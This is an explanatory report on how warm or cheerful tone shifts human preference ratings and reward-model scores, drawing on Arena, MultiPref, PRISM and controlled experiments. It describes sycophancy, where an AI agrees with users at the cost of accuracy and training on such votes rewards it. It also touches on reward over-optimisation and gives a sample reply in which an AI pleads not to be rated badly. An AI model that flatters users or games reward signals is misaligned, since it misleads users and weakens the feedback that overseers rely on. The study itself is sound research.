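# How emotional tone and warmth affect human ratings and reward-model scores of AI responses

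## Emotional tone, warmth and the scoring of AI responses

The emotional tone of an AI response is the feeling its wording expresses, from hostile through neutral to enthusiastic. Two replies can give the same facts and advice in different tones. AI developers use people's ratings of replies to compare models and to train new ones. If people score a friendly reply above a plain one with the same content, developers who rely on those scores will tend to build friendlier models, whether or not they intend to.

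It is hard to tell whether people do score replies this way, because tone and substance change together in ordinary replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt answer tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm answer calls the panic a normal reaction, then suggests practising once and choosing the one or two points the audience should remember. Lambert uses the pair to illustrate style, but the warm answer also gives different, arguably better, advice. Someone who prefers it may be rewarding the kindness or the advice, and we can't tell which from the vote alone. Researchers who want to isolate tone therefore often use counterfactual rewrites, which change one attribute of a response and keep the rest as close as possible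 to the original.

### Sentiment, warmth, agreement and distress

Discussions of "emotional" AI responses often conflate four properties that can vary separately. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and says they think it is Sydney.

| Manner | Reply |
|---|---|
| Neutral | The capital of Australia is Canberra. |
| Positive sentiment | The capital is Canberra, a splendid city on a beautiful lake! |
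| Warmth | It's Canberra. Sydney is a very natural guess, so don't feel bad about it, and do ask if you're revising for something. |
| Agreement with the user | Sydney, as you thought. |
| Distress | The capital is Canberra. Please don't rate this badly. I am frightened of what happens to me when I fail. |

Positive sentiment means cheerful or approving words, whatever they are about. The reply about the lake has plenty of them but contains nothing that shows interest in the person asking. Most readers would call a letter of condolence warm, even though its words are sad and a program that counts positive and negative words would mark it as negative.

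Warmth is the degree to which a response leads readers to infer friendly, caring intent. This definition follows Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, who also count trustworthiness among the qualities a warm reply signals. By this definition, warmth depends partly on the reader, so two people can disagree about how warm a reply is without either misreading it. Researchers still have to produce warmth through particular wording, and the wording Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models to use, such as expressions of empathy and validating language, is close to agreement. When a user's guess is wrong, for example, a kind reply such as "Your guess makes sense" is only slightly different from the false claim "Your guess is right."

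A response is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Confirming a correct belief is not sycophancy. In the table, the sycophantic reply is also among the coldest and the warm reply corrects the user, so warmth and sycophancy can occur separately. They may still be correlated in real data, and researchers who measure only one can easily attribute the other's effect to it.

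In a distressed response, the AI system speaks as if it were suffering, afraid or in need of pity, whether or not it feels anything. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy (working out what another person feels) from affective empathy (sharing the feeling), and distress differs from both. A chatbot that tells a bereaved user "my heart aches for you" uses the language of affective empathy, but the focus is still on the user's loss, whereas a distressed response directs the user's concern toward the chatbot.

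### From ratings to a reward model

A preference rating is a person's score for one response, or their choice between two responses to the same prompt. Lambert describes a simple scale for scoring single responses, from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). The scale doesn't mention tone, although a rater could consider it when judging how helpful a response is. Other projects use finer scales, such as the 1 to 100 scale in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings by people in many countries.

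Developers more often train on pairwise choices, in which a rater sees two responses and picks one, sometimes also marking how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other. The even number of points ruled out a tie, and the researchers then reduced each answer to a win or loss for training. This design could matter a good deal for tone. When two responses have equal substance and the rater cannot declare a tie, a slight liking for the friendlier one can decide the choice and is then recorded as a full win. Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous models, does allow ties. A third format, the thumbs up or thumbs down button in a chat product, records a reaction to a single response.

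None of these formats guarantees that the preferred response is correct. As Lambert points out, it only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. He also asks, crediting a suggestion by the researcher John Schulman, whether the person who wrote the prompt should rate the answers. A separate rater has not put their own beliefs in the prompt for a response to flatter.

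A reward model is a model trained on preference ratings to give any response a numerical score. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and adding a small final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here A and B are two responses to the same prompt, P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A, r_A and r_B are the responses' scores, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 for A gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the difference between scores. A score of 7 is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

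Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training procedure computes −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher and large when the rejected response scores higher. The procedure then changes the parameters to lower the average of this quantity over the dataset.

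The procedure does not separate good reasons for a choice from bad ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the score as representing whatever aspects of a response the annotator is using, and the reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device. Suppose, for example, that raters choose a warm reply over a neutral version with identical content 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model reproduces that rate with a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose raters also choose a more accurate neutral answer over a less accurate neutral one 60% of the time, which gives the same score difference. If the two advantages add, a warm version of the less accurate answer scores the same as the neutral version of the more accurate one.

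A reward model's score depends on the prompt as well as the response, so the model can in principle give warmth a high value after a message about bereavement and none after a question about tax. Whether it does so depends on the data. Pooling raters' choices can also hide differences between raters. A 60% preference for warmth could mean that every rater leans slightly that way, or that six raters in ten always want warmth and the other four never do. In the second case, an ordinary reward model fitted to the pooled choices produces one score for both groups.

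Developers use the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect ratings and fit the reward model to them. The language model then writes many responses, and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that score highly. To stop the language model drifting too far from its starting point, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score. This penalty is a constant, λ, times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities of producing each response have moved from the original ones.

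That last step can turn raters' mild preference for warmth into a much stronger tendency in the model. Suppose a model starts out writing the warm and neutral versions equally often, and the warm version scores 0.41 higher. At the optimum of the penalised objective, training multiplies the odds of the warm version by exp(0.41/λ). With λ at 1, the model writes the warm version 60% of the time, the same rate at which raters preferred it. With λ at 0.1, it does so 98% of the time. Actual training runs don't reach the exact optimum, but a weaker penalty still gives a small preference in the ratings a larger effect on the output.

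Training a language model too hard against a reward model can also lead to what researchers call over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising but stops tracking the preferences it was meant to capture. In an experiment Lambert describes, Anthropic researchers split a set of preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a language model against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. The experiment shows that this can happen with preference scores in general, but it did not look at tone specifically.

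Developers also use AI judges, which are language models instructed to score or compare responses. Developers can give an AI judge a written standard, such as "ignore politeness", instead of a fitted formula, but the judge may not follow the instruction.

### When a preference for warmth is a bias

Whether a preference for warmth is an error depends on the purpose of the scoring. Here, "tone bias" means a change in score caused by emotional tone when tone should not count for that purpose.

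Suppose a user writes that her father died on Tuesday and asks how to tell her young children. A reply that coldly lists accurate facts about children's understanding of death partly fails her, because warmth is part of the help. A rater who marks it down for coldness is rating correctly. Lambert makes a broader case for style, objecting to the dismissal of RLHF as "just style transfer". He argues that style is bound up with the information itself, and that making a model more enjoyable to use is valuable.

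A user might ask how much of a painkiller he can safely take alongside a blood thinner. He needs the right dose, or a warning not to combine the two, in words he can't misread. If one reply gives the correct warning curtly and another warmly recommends a dangerous dose, a rater who prefers the warm reply has made a serious mistake. If both replies are correct and equally clear, preferring the warmer one doesn't harm the user, but it is still a tone bias if someone then treats the ratings as a measure of medical accuracy.

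Many requests fall between these cases. A frightened parent asking about a child's fever needs accurate advice on when to call a doctor, and may understand it better if the reply is calm and kind. Warmth is then useful because it affects what the parent understands and does, which a rater reading the exchange cannot observe. The rater may be right to prefer the warm reply, but this can't be confirmed from the rating alone.

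### Psychological reasons to expect an effect

Four ideas from psychology, all older than today's language-model chatbots, give reasons to think that tone will move ratings. They make partly different predictions.

The stereotype content model, developed by Susan Fiske and colleagues, holds that people judge one another mainly on warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can carry out their intentions). If readers treat a chatbot as a social partner, they will form an impression of its warmth even when the instructions ask only about quality. The model then predicts that warmth will raise a reply's rating even when the reader thinks the reply is no more accurate than the alternative.

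The halo effect is the tendency for an overall good impression to influence judgements of particular qualities. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men on separate qualities were more closely correlated than the qualities themselves plausibly could be. If the effect applies to AI responses, readers will rate a warm reply as more accurate or more useful than a neutral one with the same content. Researchers can look for this by asking readers to rate friendliness and accuracy separately.

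One recent experiment fits that prediction. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and, independently, minimal, medium or maximal competence. The 58 participants in this part of the study rated it on seven-point scales. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised ratings of usefulness by about half a point and of trust by about 0.6, with nearly all of the gain coming between the minimal and medium levels. The same change in competence raised them by 3.0 and 2.3. Warmth therefore affected ratings that were not meant to measure it, but far less than competence did. However, the chatbot wrote new replies under each instruction, so the warmer ones may have contained more useful material, and a halo effect is only one possible explanation.

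According to Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore's account of feelings as information, people often replace a hard question, such as how good a reply is, with an easier one, such as how they feel about it. A reply that reassures the reader should therefore score higher, and one that leaves the reader uneasy should score lower. The effect should shrink if the reader notices that the feeling has nothing to do with quality. The prediction is less certain for a response that expresses distress, because the reader may hold their discomfort against the reply or interpret it as sympathy and score generously.

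The lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik, treats judgement as inference from visible cues to a quality the observer cannot see. It separates how well a cue tracks the hidden quality from how heavily people rely on it. A considerate tone may be a fair cue to a human adviser's accuracy, since someone who takes care over the wording may also have taken care over the facts. A language model can produce the same tone with no extra effort, and training it against a reward model that scores warm responses higher can weaken whatever link there was between tone and accuracy. The lens model also predicts that readers will rely on tone most when they cannot check the substance. Anyone can look up the capital of Australia, but few raters can verify a drug interaction, so on this account tone should sway them most on the kind of question where a wrong answer does the most damage.

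## What votes and preference datasets show

In several public datasets, people have compared or rated many thousands of AI responses, mostly for purposes unrelated to tone. Researchers later labelled the tone of each response and checked whether warmer or more cheerful ones did better. Their results range from a large advantage to almost none. Nobody rewrote these responses to change only the tone, so the results are correlations, and it is hard to work out what else differed along with the tone.

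### Cheerful and hostile replies on Arena

In April 2025 Arena introduced sentiment control, which estimates how much of a model's leaderboard standing is associated with tone and emojis and removes that part. Its researchers used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of the chatbot's side of each conversation, and told it to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject was happy or sad.

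| Label | What the classifier was to look for |
|---|---|
| Very positive | Extreme enthusiasm, excitement, strong encouragement |
| Positive | Friendly, supportive, slightly cheerful |
| Neutral | Calm, factual, little emotion |
| Negative | Slightly dismissive, mildly critical or frustrated |
| Very negative | Strongly dismissive, angry or sarcastic |

Under these definitions, a gentle letter of condolence should count as positive despite its sad words. But the labels don't separate warmth from enthusiasm. A friendly, supportive response counts as "positive", but it must express excitement to count as "very positive".

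Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time.

The 64% win rate of very positive over neutral replies equals a lead of about 100 points on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one (400 × log₁₀(0.64/0.36) ≈ 100). The 78% win rate of very positive over negative replies equals about 220 points, and the 54% win rate of very negative over neutral replies equals only 28. If tone alone caused the 64% win rate, a model that was always very positive would lead an equally good but always neutral model by about 100 points.

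The raw win rates can't establish that. If the more capable models also happen to be the more cheerful ones, cheerful replies will win often even if voters pay no attention to tone. Arena's researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression, which extends the Bradley-Terry model with terms for style:

log-odds(A beats B) = (s_A − s_B) + w · (x_A − x_B)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, x_A and x_B are the measured style features of their responses (length, formatting, emoji count and tone), and w holds one weight for each feature. A model that wins regardless of its style gets a high strength. The weights are estimated from how results vary with style after accounting for the models' strengths. This is possible because the same model's style varies between conversations. The adjusted leaderboard ranks models by strength alone.

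After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. Some of the votes for Grok-3 and Maverick were associated with their style. Those votes weren't necessarily mistaken, since a voter may reasonably enjoy a lively answer.

The researchers also ran the regression with only tone and emojis, dropping the formatting terms, and found that positive tone still had a strong positive effect. They present this as a way to disentangle tone from other style cues, but the regression that includes formatting is a better test of whether tone matters separately. If cheerful replies also tend to have more headings and bold text, dropping the formatting terms mixes the effect of formatting into the estimate for tone.

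Arena interprets the win rates as a sign that voters prefer emotional replies, whether positive or negative, to dry ones. The data only partly support this, because mildly negative replies did worse than neutral ones. Arena suggests that very negative replies did well because users sometimes ask a chatbot to "roast" them. A polite deflection would not do what those users asked.

### The friendlier response in three datasets

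Arena's labels place each response on a fixed scale, whereas *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compares the two responses in each pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the response that showed more of a given trait, such as a friendlier tone, or recorded that the trait didn't distinguish them. The researchers then checked how often its pick matched the response people had preferred. The same labelled pairs can be compared with the choices of any group of raters.

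They measured the match with Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In this formula, p_o is the observed share of pairs on which the two picks agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. The calculation excludes pairs in which either pick was a tie. The researchers set p_e at 0.5 because the responses were shown to the annotating model in random order, so p_o equals (1 + κ)/2. A kappa of 1 means people always chose the friendlier response, 0 means they chose it half the time, and −1 means they never chose it.

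They applied the method to three datasets. The Arena data were 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses to prompts from earlier datasets, and two expert and two non-expert annotators judged each pair. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations, in which participants rated replies to their own prompts.

| The preferred response more often... | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
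|---|---|---|---|
| has a friendlier tone | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| is more empathetic to the user | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| is more polite | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| has a more enthusiastic tone | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| expresses more emotion | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| is more verbose | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

These kappas mean that people preferred the friendlier response in 71% of decided pairs in MultiPref, 61.5% in PRISM and 53% in Arena. MultiPref annotators favoured every kind of positive tone about equally. Arena voters somewhat liked enthusiasm and displays of emotion but were almost indifferent to friendliness and politeness. PRISM participants favoured politeness, empathy and friendliness, but displays of emotion made no difference to them. Arena voters would therefore appear to care more about tone than PRISM participants if a study measured only enthusiasm, and less if it measured only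 friendliness.

Kappa covers only the pairs in which a trait differs, so Findeis and colleagues also multiply it by the share of such pairs and call the product "strength". Friendliness differs in 30% of pairs in MultiPref, 36% on Arena and 41% in PRISM, which gives a friendlier tone strengths of 0.12, 0.02 and 0.09. Verbosity differs in nearly every pair and has strengths of 0.34, 0.16 and 0.26. Its strength is higher even in MultiPref, where a friendlier tone, when it differs, predicts the choice better than length does.

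The reliability of these figures depends on the annotating model. Two of the researchers labelled ten traits in 101 Arena comparisons by hand. The model's politeness labels matched theirs 87% of the time when both marked a difference. But the two researchers hardly agreed beyond chance on whether politeness differed at all (a kappa of 0.09), and friendliness was not among the ten traits. More worrying, two annotating models disagreed on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies were more polite than GPT-4o's. The Gemini annotator rated Gemini's replies more polite, with a strength of 0.47, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them less polite, at −0.22. The researchers couldn't tell whether the annotators favoured their own family of models or just understood politeness differently. All the dataset figures above come from the Gemini annotator, and a different one might change them noticeably.

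### Ratings in PRISM

PRISM is more detailed because its participants rated every response instead of only choosing one. Participants opened each conversation with their own prompt, saw up to four replies from different models, and scored each reply from 1 to 100. About six in ten conversations were about the participant's values or a controversial topic.

In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) scored these replies with Google Jigsaw's Perspective API, a set of classifiers built for online comments. Each classifier gives the probability that a text has some attribute, such as compassion, curiosity or toxicity. They then estimated how the ratings changed with each attribute, holding the others fixed and accounting for differences between models, users and conversations.

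They report that "personable" replies, meaning those that tell personal stories or express curiosity, generally scored lower. As the probability of a personal story went from 0 to 1, the rating fell by 48%, and for curiosity it fell by 15%. (The paper gives a tenth of each figure, as the effect of a 10% increase.) Readers could dislike a chatbot's personal stories for reasons unrelated to warmth, because the chatbot is claiming experiences it hasn't had. Compassion, which the classifier defines as concern, empathy or support for others' feelings, is much closer to what this report calls warmth, and it raised the rating by 19% over the same range. Reasoning combined with nuance had a far larger effect, more than tripling the rating.

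More curious replies had lower ratings on average but were more likely to be the top-rated reply in their conversation. People would therefore seem to like curiosity in a dataset that keeps only the top-rated replies, but to dislike it in one that keeps the scores.

Kyrychenko and colleagues did not include length among their predictors, but Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) did in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, which analyzed 29,347 PRISM responses rated by 1,396 people. They compared replies to the same prompt by the same participant, so a generous rater or an easy question could not affect the result. Their regression also included the model that wrote each reply, its position on the screen and twelve features of its text. Two of these features concern tone. One is a score from a rule-based program that rates words as positive or negative, and the other is a count of phrases of praise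 or validation, such as "great question", "I completely understand" and "thank you for sharing".

An increase of one standard deviation in positive sentiment was associated with 0.19 more rating points out of 100, and the same increase in validation phrases with 0.09 more. Length had a much larger association, at 5.56 points, followed by relevance to the prompt at 3.69 and lists and headings at 1.93. The language of refusals and AI disclaimers was associated with 2.14 fewer points. The two tone effects are tiny compared with the 52-point gap between the best and worst reply in a typical conversation. The reported standard errors for the other features range from 0.16 to 0.31 points. If those for tone are similar, neither tone estimate is clearly different from zero.

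These measures of warmth are rather crude, though. Counting cheerful words misses warmth expressed in sad ones, and the list of validation phrases includes "absolutely" and "I am happy to", which a chatbot can produce without any attention to the user. The replies also came from late 2023 models and were capped in length, with a median of 57 words, which left little room for warmth to vary.

An average near zero could also result from strong effects that cancel out. Chen and colleagues estimated how much the weight on each feature varied between people and between conversations. For positive sentiment, they found no detectable variation between people. The estimated variation between conversations was much larger, with a standard deviation of 0.14 on a scale where the average weight on length is 0.23, but they did not test it for significance. If that estimate is right, participants rewarded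 cheerful wording in some conversations and penalised it in others, which may be because warmth suits some requests better than others. A single weight for tone, of the kind a leaderboard adjustment uses, would then describe neither sort of conversation well.

### What people say they want

Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how much various qualities of a response mattered to them. The seven qualities that Chen and colleagues studied did not include friendliness, so these ratings don't show how much participants valued it. Helpfulness was rated highest, at 89.6 out of 100, followed by factual and informative content at 88.7. Reflecting the participant's own values was rated lowest, at 54.2.

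The researchers then checked whether people who gave a quality more importance in the survey also rewarded it more when rating. When the researchers measured the quality by a feature of the text, such as the density of numbers and names as a stand-in for factual content, stated priorities made no detectable difference (average effect 0.09 rating points, standard error 0.08). When they instead profiled each model by how strongly other participants perceived each quality in its replies, stated priorities did predict ratings (average effect 0.85 points, standard error 0.23). Someone who said factual content mattered tended to favour models that other people found factual, but not the particular replies that contained the most figures and names.

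Length carried more weight in the ratings than any other feature, though the survey did not mention it. Participants who asked for shorter answers when commenting on replies in other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation of such requests. Survey answers did not improve predictions of which reply a person would rate higher, and comments improved accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points.

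PRISM didn't include a question about warmth, so it can't show whether people who want a warm assistant give warm replies higher scores. The results for other qualities suggest that answers to a general question would poorly predict how people react to particular sentences. A person could sincerely say that friendliness doesn't matter and still give higher scores to replies that open with a kind word, or ask for a friendly assistant and find such openings tiresome.

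After each conversation, participants also rated their highest-scored reply on each of the seven qualities and said how much each quality had influenced their choice. A strong halo effect should have made cheerful replies seem better on every quality. However, neither positive sentiment nor validation was the text feature most closely tied to participants' perception of any quality. Perceived factual content, for instance, was most closely tied to length. The two tone measures also had no detectable relation to the reasons people gave for their choices. This is some evidence against a halo from tone in PRISM, although people rated these qualities only for replies they already liked, which makes any halo harder to detect.

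### Empathy, agreement and insults

The psychological reasons to expect a preference for warmth apply equally to compliments, agreement and other things that often accompany it. Findeis and colleagues measured these separately and found that a dataset can favour one without favouring the others.

MultiPref annotators preferred the more empathetic response (a kappa of 0.45) and the one that complimented the user's question more (0.47). They were indifferent to whether a response agreed with the user (0.04). In the few pairs where one response agreed with the user more despite being factually wrong, they chose it 32% of the time. Empathy hardly affected Arena voters, but they preferred the response that agreed with the user more in about 65% of decided pairs. The rate was almost the same when the annotating model judged the agreement to be factually wrong. In PRISM, the kappa for agreement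 was 0.12, and raters slightly disfavored agreement that was factually wrong.

The figures for mistaken agreement rest on only 2% to 5% of pairs, and the annotating model was unreliable on facts, matching the researchers' picks for the more factually correct response only 64% of the time in the hand-labelled Arena sample. The difference between the datasets in plain agreement is more reliable. It also fits how the data were collected, since Arena voters had put their own opinions in the prompts and MultiPref annotators had not. Training on MultiPref would push a model towards kindness and training on Arena would push it towards agreement, but developers might call either model "warmer".

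Two further analyses support Arena's finding that very negative replies sometimes win. Among 10,000 Arena comparisons, Findeis and colleagues found 70 in which one response was more offensive than the other. Voters chose the more offensive response in 87% of these, while annotators in MultiPref chose it only 15% of the time. In PRISM, Kyrychenko and colleagues found that more toxic replies had lower ratings on average but better odds of being the top-rated reply. The second effect appeared only in conversations about controversial topics. Users whose prompts were toxic also rated toxic replies higher than other users did. Hostility therefore seems to please a small number of people who ask for it and put off most others, which is different from a general taste for emotional expression.

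### Why the estimates disagree

Studies disagree partly because they define tone differently, which is easiest to see in two analyses of votes on Arena. Arena's researchers found that very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, while Findeis and colleagues found that the friendlier reply won only 53% of the time. But very positive replies are enthusiastic, and in the second analysis the more enthusiastic reply won about 58% of the time, which closes half the gap. The method of comparison may explain some of the rest. Comparing very positive replies with neutral ones selects pairs that differ a lot, while a relative label counts a slightly more enthusiastic reply the same as a wildly enthusiastic one. The votes also come from different periods. The second analysis used votes from the summer of 2024, before the arrival of the more expressive models that prompted sentiment control.

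Length is an obvious possible explanation for the disagreement within PRISM, where the association with tone is substantial in the analyses that don't control for length and almost disappears in the one that does. The analyses also measured tone differently, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the control. The kappas allow a rough test. Suppose friendlier replies won only because they tended to be longer. PRISM participants chose the more verbose reply in 63.5% of decided pairs and the friendlier one in 61.5%, so the friendlier reply would have to be the longer one in about 93% of pairs. On Arena, where the figures are 58% and 53%, an overlap of 69% would be enough. In MultiPref, even complete overlap would not be enough, because the friendlier reply won more often (71%) than the longer one (67.5%). The test is inconclusive because it treats slightly longer and much longer replies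 alike, and friendlier replies may be much longer. Length could easily explain the small preference for friendliness on Arena, but probably not the large one in MultiPref.

A control for the model that wrote each reply is harder to interpret. In Chen and colleagues' data, the replies to a given prompt came from different models. If participants liked one model because nearly all its replies were warm, the term for that model would include that effect. The weight on sentiment would then reflect only whether people preferred a model's replies when they were more positive than usual for that model. Model and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve text features raised this to 25.6%. Omitting the model terms would be no better, because the weight on sentiment would then include the effect of whatever else the warm models did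 well. The weight could be small with the control and large without it, and the true effect of warmth may lie anywhere between the two.

Differences between raters probably matter too. Arena votes may be noisier, but that can't be the whole explanation. Noise would weaken every association, and many are about half as strong on Arena as in MultiPref. The kappa for giving more examples, for instance, falls from 0.49 to 0.24, and the one for verbosity from 0.35 to 0.16. But the kappa for friendliness falls much further, from 0.42 to 0.06, and the one for politeness falls from 0.41 to 0.01. Expertise can't be the whole explanation either, because the experts, the non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo within MultiPref differed by no more than about 0.06 in strength on friendliness, while MultiPref and Arena differ by 0.10.

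A better explanation may be whether raters wrote the prompts themselves. Someone who asked for a piece of code can see whether the reply meets their need. An annotator reading a stranger's request knows less about what would help, so the lens model predicts that they will rely more on visible cues such as a considerate tone. But PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts and still showed a moderate preference for friendliness, so this can't be the only difference between the groups.

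PRISM and Arena also differed in their prompts. Friendliness may matter more when someone is discussing their values than when they want a spreadsheet formula, which could explain why PRISM participants responded to it more than Arena voters did. MultiPref allows a partial test because some of its prompts come from Arena. If annotators still preferred the friendlier response on those prompts, the choice of prompts could not explain the gap between the two datasets. However, Findeis and colleagues report only one figure for MultiPref as a whole, without separating out the Arena prompts.

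Differences in quality confound all of these estimates, and refusals are the easiest case to examine. They tend to be flat or slightly dismissive in tone. In the 7% of Arena comparisons where one reply refused and voters picked a winner, the refusal lost about 87% of the time. Arena's regression has no term for refusals. If the neutral reply had refused in 7% of the contests between very positive and neutral replies, removing those contests would lower the very positive replies' win rate from 64% to about 62%. Refusals at that rate would explain very little of the advantage, although they could well explain more of why mildly negative replies do poorly.

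Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, examined Anthropic's dataset of about 169,000 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Length was a minor issue, since the preferred response was on average less than three words longer. When they trained reward models on the pairs, adding a toxicity score helped more than adding length, raising the share of pairs ranked correctly from 72% to 78%. Hostile or offensive wording therefore helps predict these choices, but the gain in accuracy doesn't measure how strongly people reacted to it, and the toxicity score doesn't distinguish a neutral reply from a kind one.

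One pair from this dataset shows how hard it can be to separate tone from advice. A user says they feel much better when they get drunk. In the rejected response, the assistant says it is glad the user is enjoying their alcohol intake and asks how they feel when they don't drink. In the preferred response, it observes that the user seems to drink to calm down and suggests deep breathing or mindfulness when they feel stressed. A program that counts cheerful words could well rate the rejected response as more positive, while a reader looking for signs of care would probably rate the preferred one as warmer. The preferred response also gives safer advice, and a regression that controls for length, formatting and model, but not for advice, would attribute the effect of that advice to whichever measure of tone correlated with it.

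## Experiments in which people rate warm and neutral responses

Experiments can isolate the effect of tone better than votes on existing responses can. Researchers write warm and plain versions of a response, or instruct a chatbot to behave in different ways, and randomly assign people to the versions. Random assignment makes the groups of people comparable, but the responses may still differ in more than tone. A chatbot told to be warm may also agree with the user more, write more or leave out a criticism, and unless researchers hold these constant, they may affect the ratings too.

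Experiments also differ in which outcomes they measure, such as whether people enjoy the conversation, trust the chatbot, believe what it tells them or are better off afterwards. A warmer tone can change one of these without changing the others.

### Friendly tone and approval

Few experiments vary tone and approval separately. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did so with 804 people and four stories from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly. The top comment on each post had judged the poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant imagined being the poster and read one AI response, which either approved of the poster's behaviour or criticised it, in either a plain style or the tone of a close friend.

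Participants then rated the response's quality and how likely they were to use the AI again, both from 1 to 7. They also rated, from 0 to 7, performance trust (whether the AI seemed capable and dependable) and moral trust (whether it seemed truthful and well-meaning). The differences below come from the researchers' regression, which includes an interaction between tone and approval.

| Rating | Effect of friendly tone on a critical response | Effect of friendly tone on an approving response | Effect of approval in a plain tone | Effect of approval in a friendly tone |
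|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.26 | −0.16 | +0.64 | +0.22 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.23 | −0.34 | +0.83 | +0.26 |
| Performance trust | +0.16 | −0.22 | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Moral trust | +0.41 | −0.22 | +0.61 | −0.02 |

Among responses with a plain tone, approving ones received higher ratings than critical ones on every measure. Making critical responses friendly had smaller effects than approval did, and only the gain in moral trust was clearly above zero. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of friendliness on their quality ratings runs from −0.07 to 0.59, so the true effect could be zero or nearly as large as that of approval. Across approving and critical responses, a friendly tone raised quality ratings by an average of only 0.05 points.

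The effect behind that average may differ between critical and approving responses. A friendly tone seems to have helped critical ones a little and, if anything, hurt approving ones. The evidence for this difference is reasonably good for moral trust, borderline for the likelihood of using the AI again, and inconclusive for quality and performance trust. One explanation is that friendliness and approval partly substitute for each other. People who have read that they were in the wrong may welcome reassurance, whereas people who have already had approval gain little from a "Hey there" and may find it insincere. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

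GPT-4o was told to keep the content the same when it wrote the friendly versions, but it didn't quite do so, which makes the effect of tone harder to interpret. In one story, the poster shares news of a pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who miscarried three weeks earlier. The plain critical response calls this poorly thought out and suggests that such insensitivity may be why the poster isn't close to the family. The friendly version calls it "a bit insensitive", says the poster probably didn't mean to upset anyone, and leaves out the remark about the family. Readers may have preferred the milder criticism rather than the friendlier tone.

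For the same story, the two approving responses match more closely in content. A friendly tone brought no gain in these responses, but tone alone may still matter. The plain version was hardly cold, since it told the poster that wanting to share the news was understandable, so a friendlier tone had less to add. Participants also saw only one response each, whereas the raters who produce preference data usually compare two. People may notice a difference in friendliness more easily side by side, and may then either reward it more or deliberately discount it.

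In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. They instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as unacceptable, and told both to stay polite, respectful and empathic. The approving version scored 0.46 points higher on quality, 0.61 higher on the likelihood of using it again, 0.43 higher on performance trust and 0.45 higher on moral trust. People therefore preferred approval even when the other version was supposed to be just as courteous.

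Neither experiment compares approval with neutrality. The live experiment compared an approving chatbot with one that condemned what the user had done, so some of the 0.46-point gap may reflect a dislike of condemnation. Even so, the gap is large enough that approval alone could make people appear to have a sizeable preference for warmth in a dataset where warmer responses also tend to take the user's side.

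### Warmth, understanding and competence

Kadambi and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth and competence independently, and also asked participants how warm and how competent it seemed. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised perceived competence by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, as the halo effect predicts. Going from minimal to maximal competence had a larger halo effect, raising perceived warmth by 0.86 points. Readers may reasonably take a thorough answer as a sign of care.

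When a study labels the warmth of existing responses and checks whether the warmer ones win, the annotators may see good answers as warm. The winners will then look warmer even if warmth didn't help them win. Researchers would need to test whether AI annotators share this tendency.

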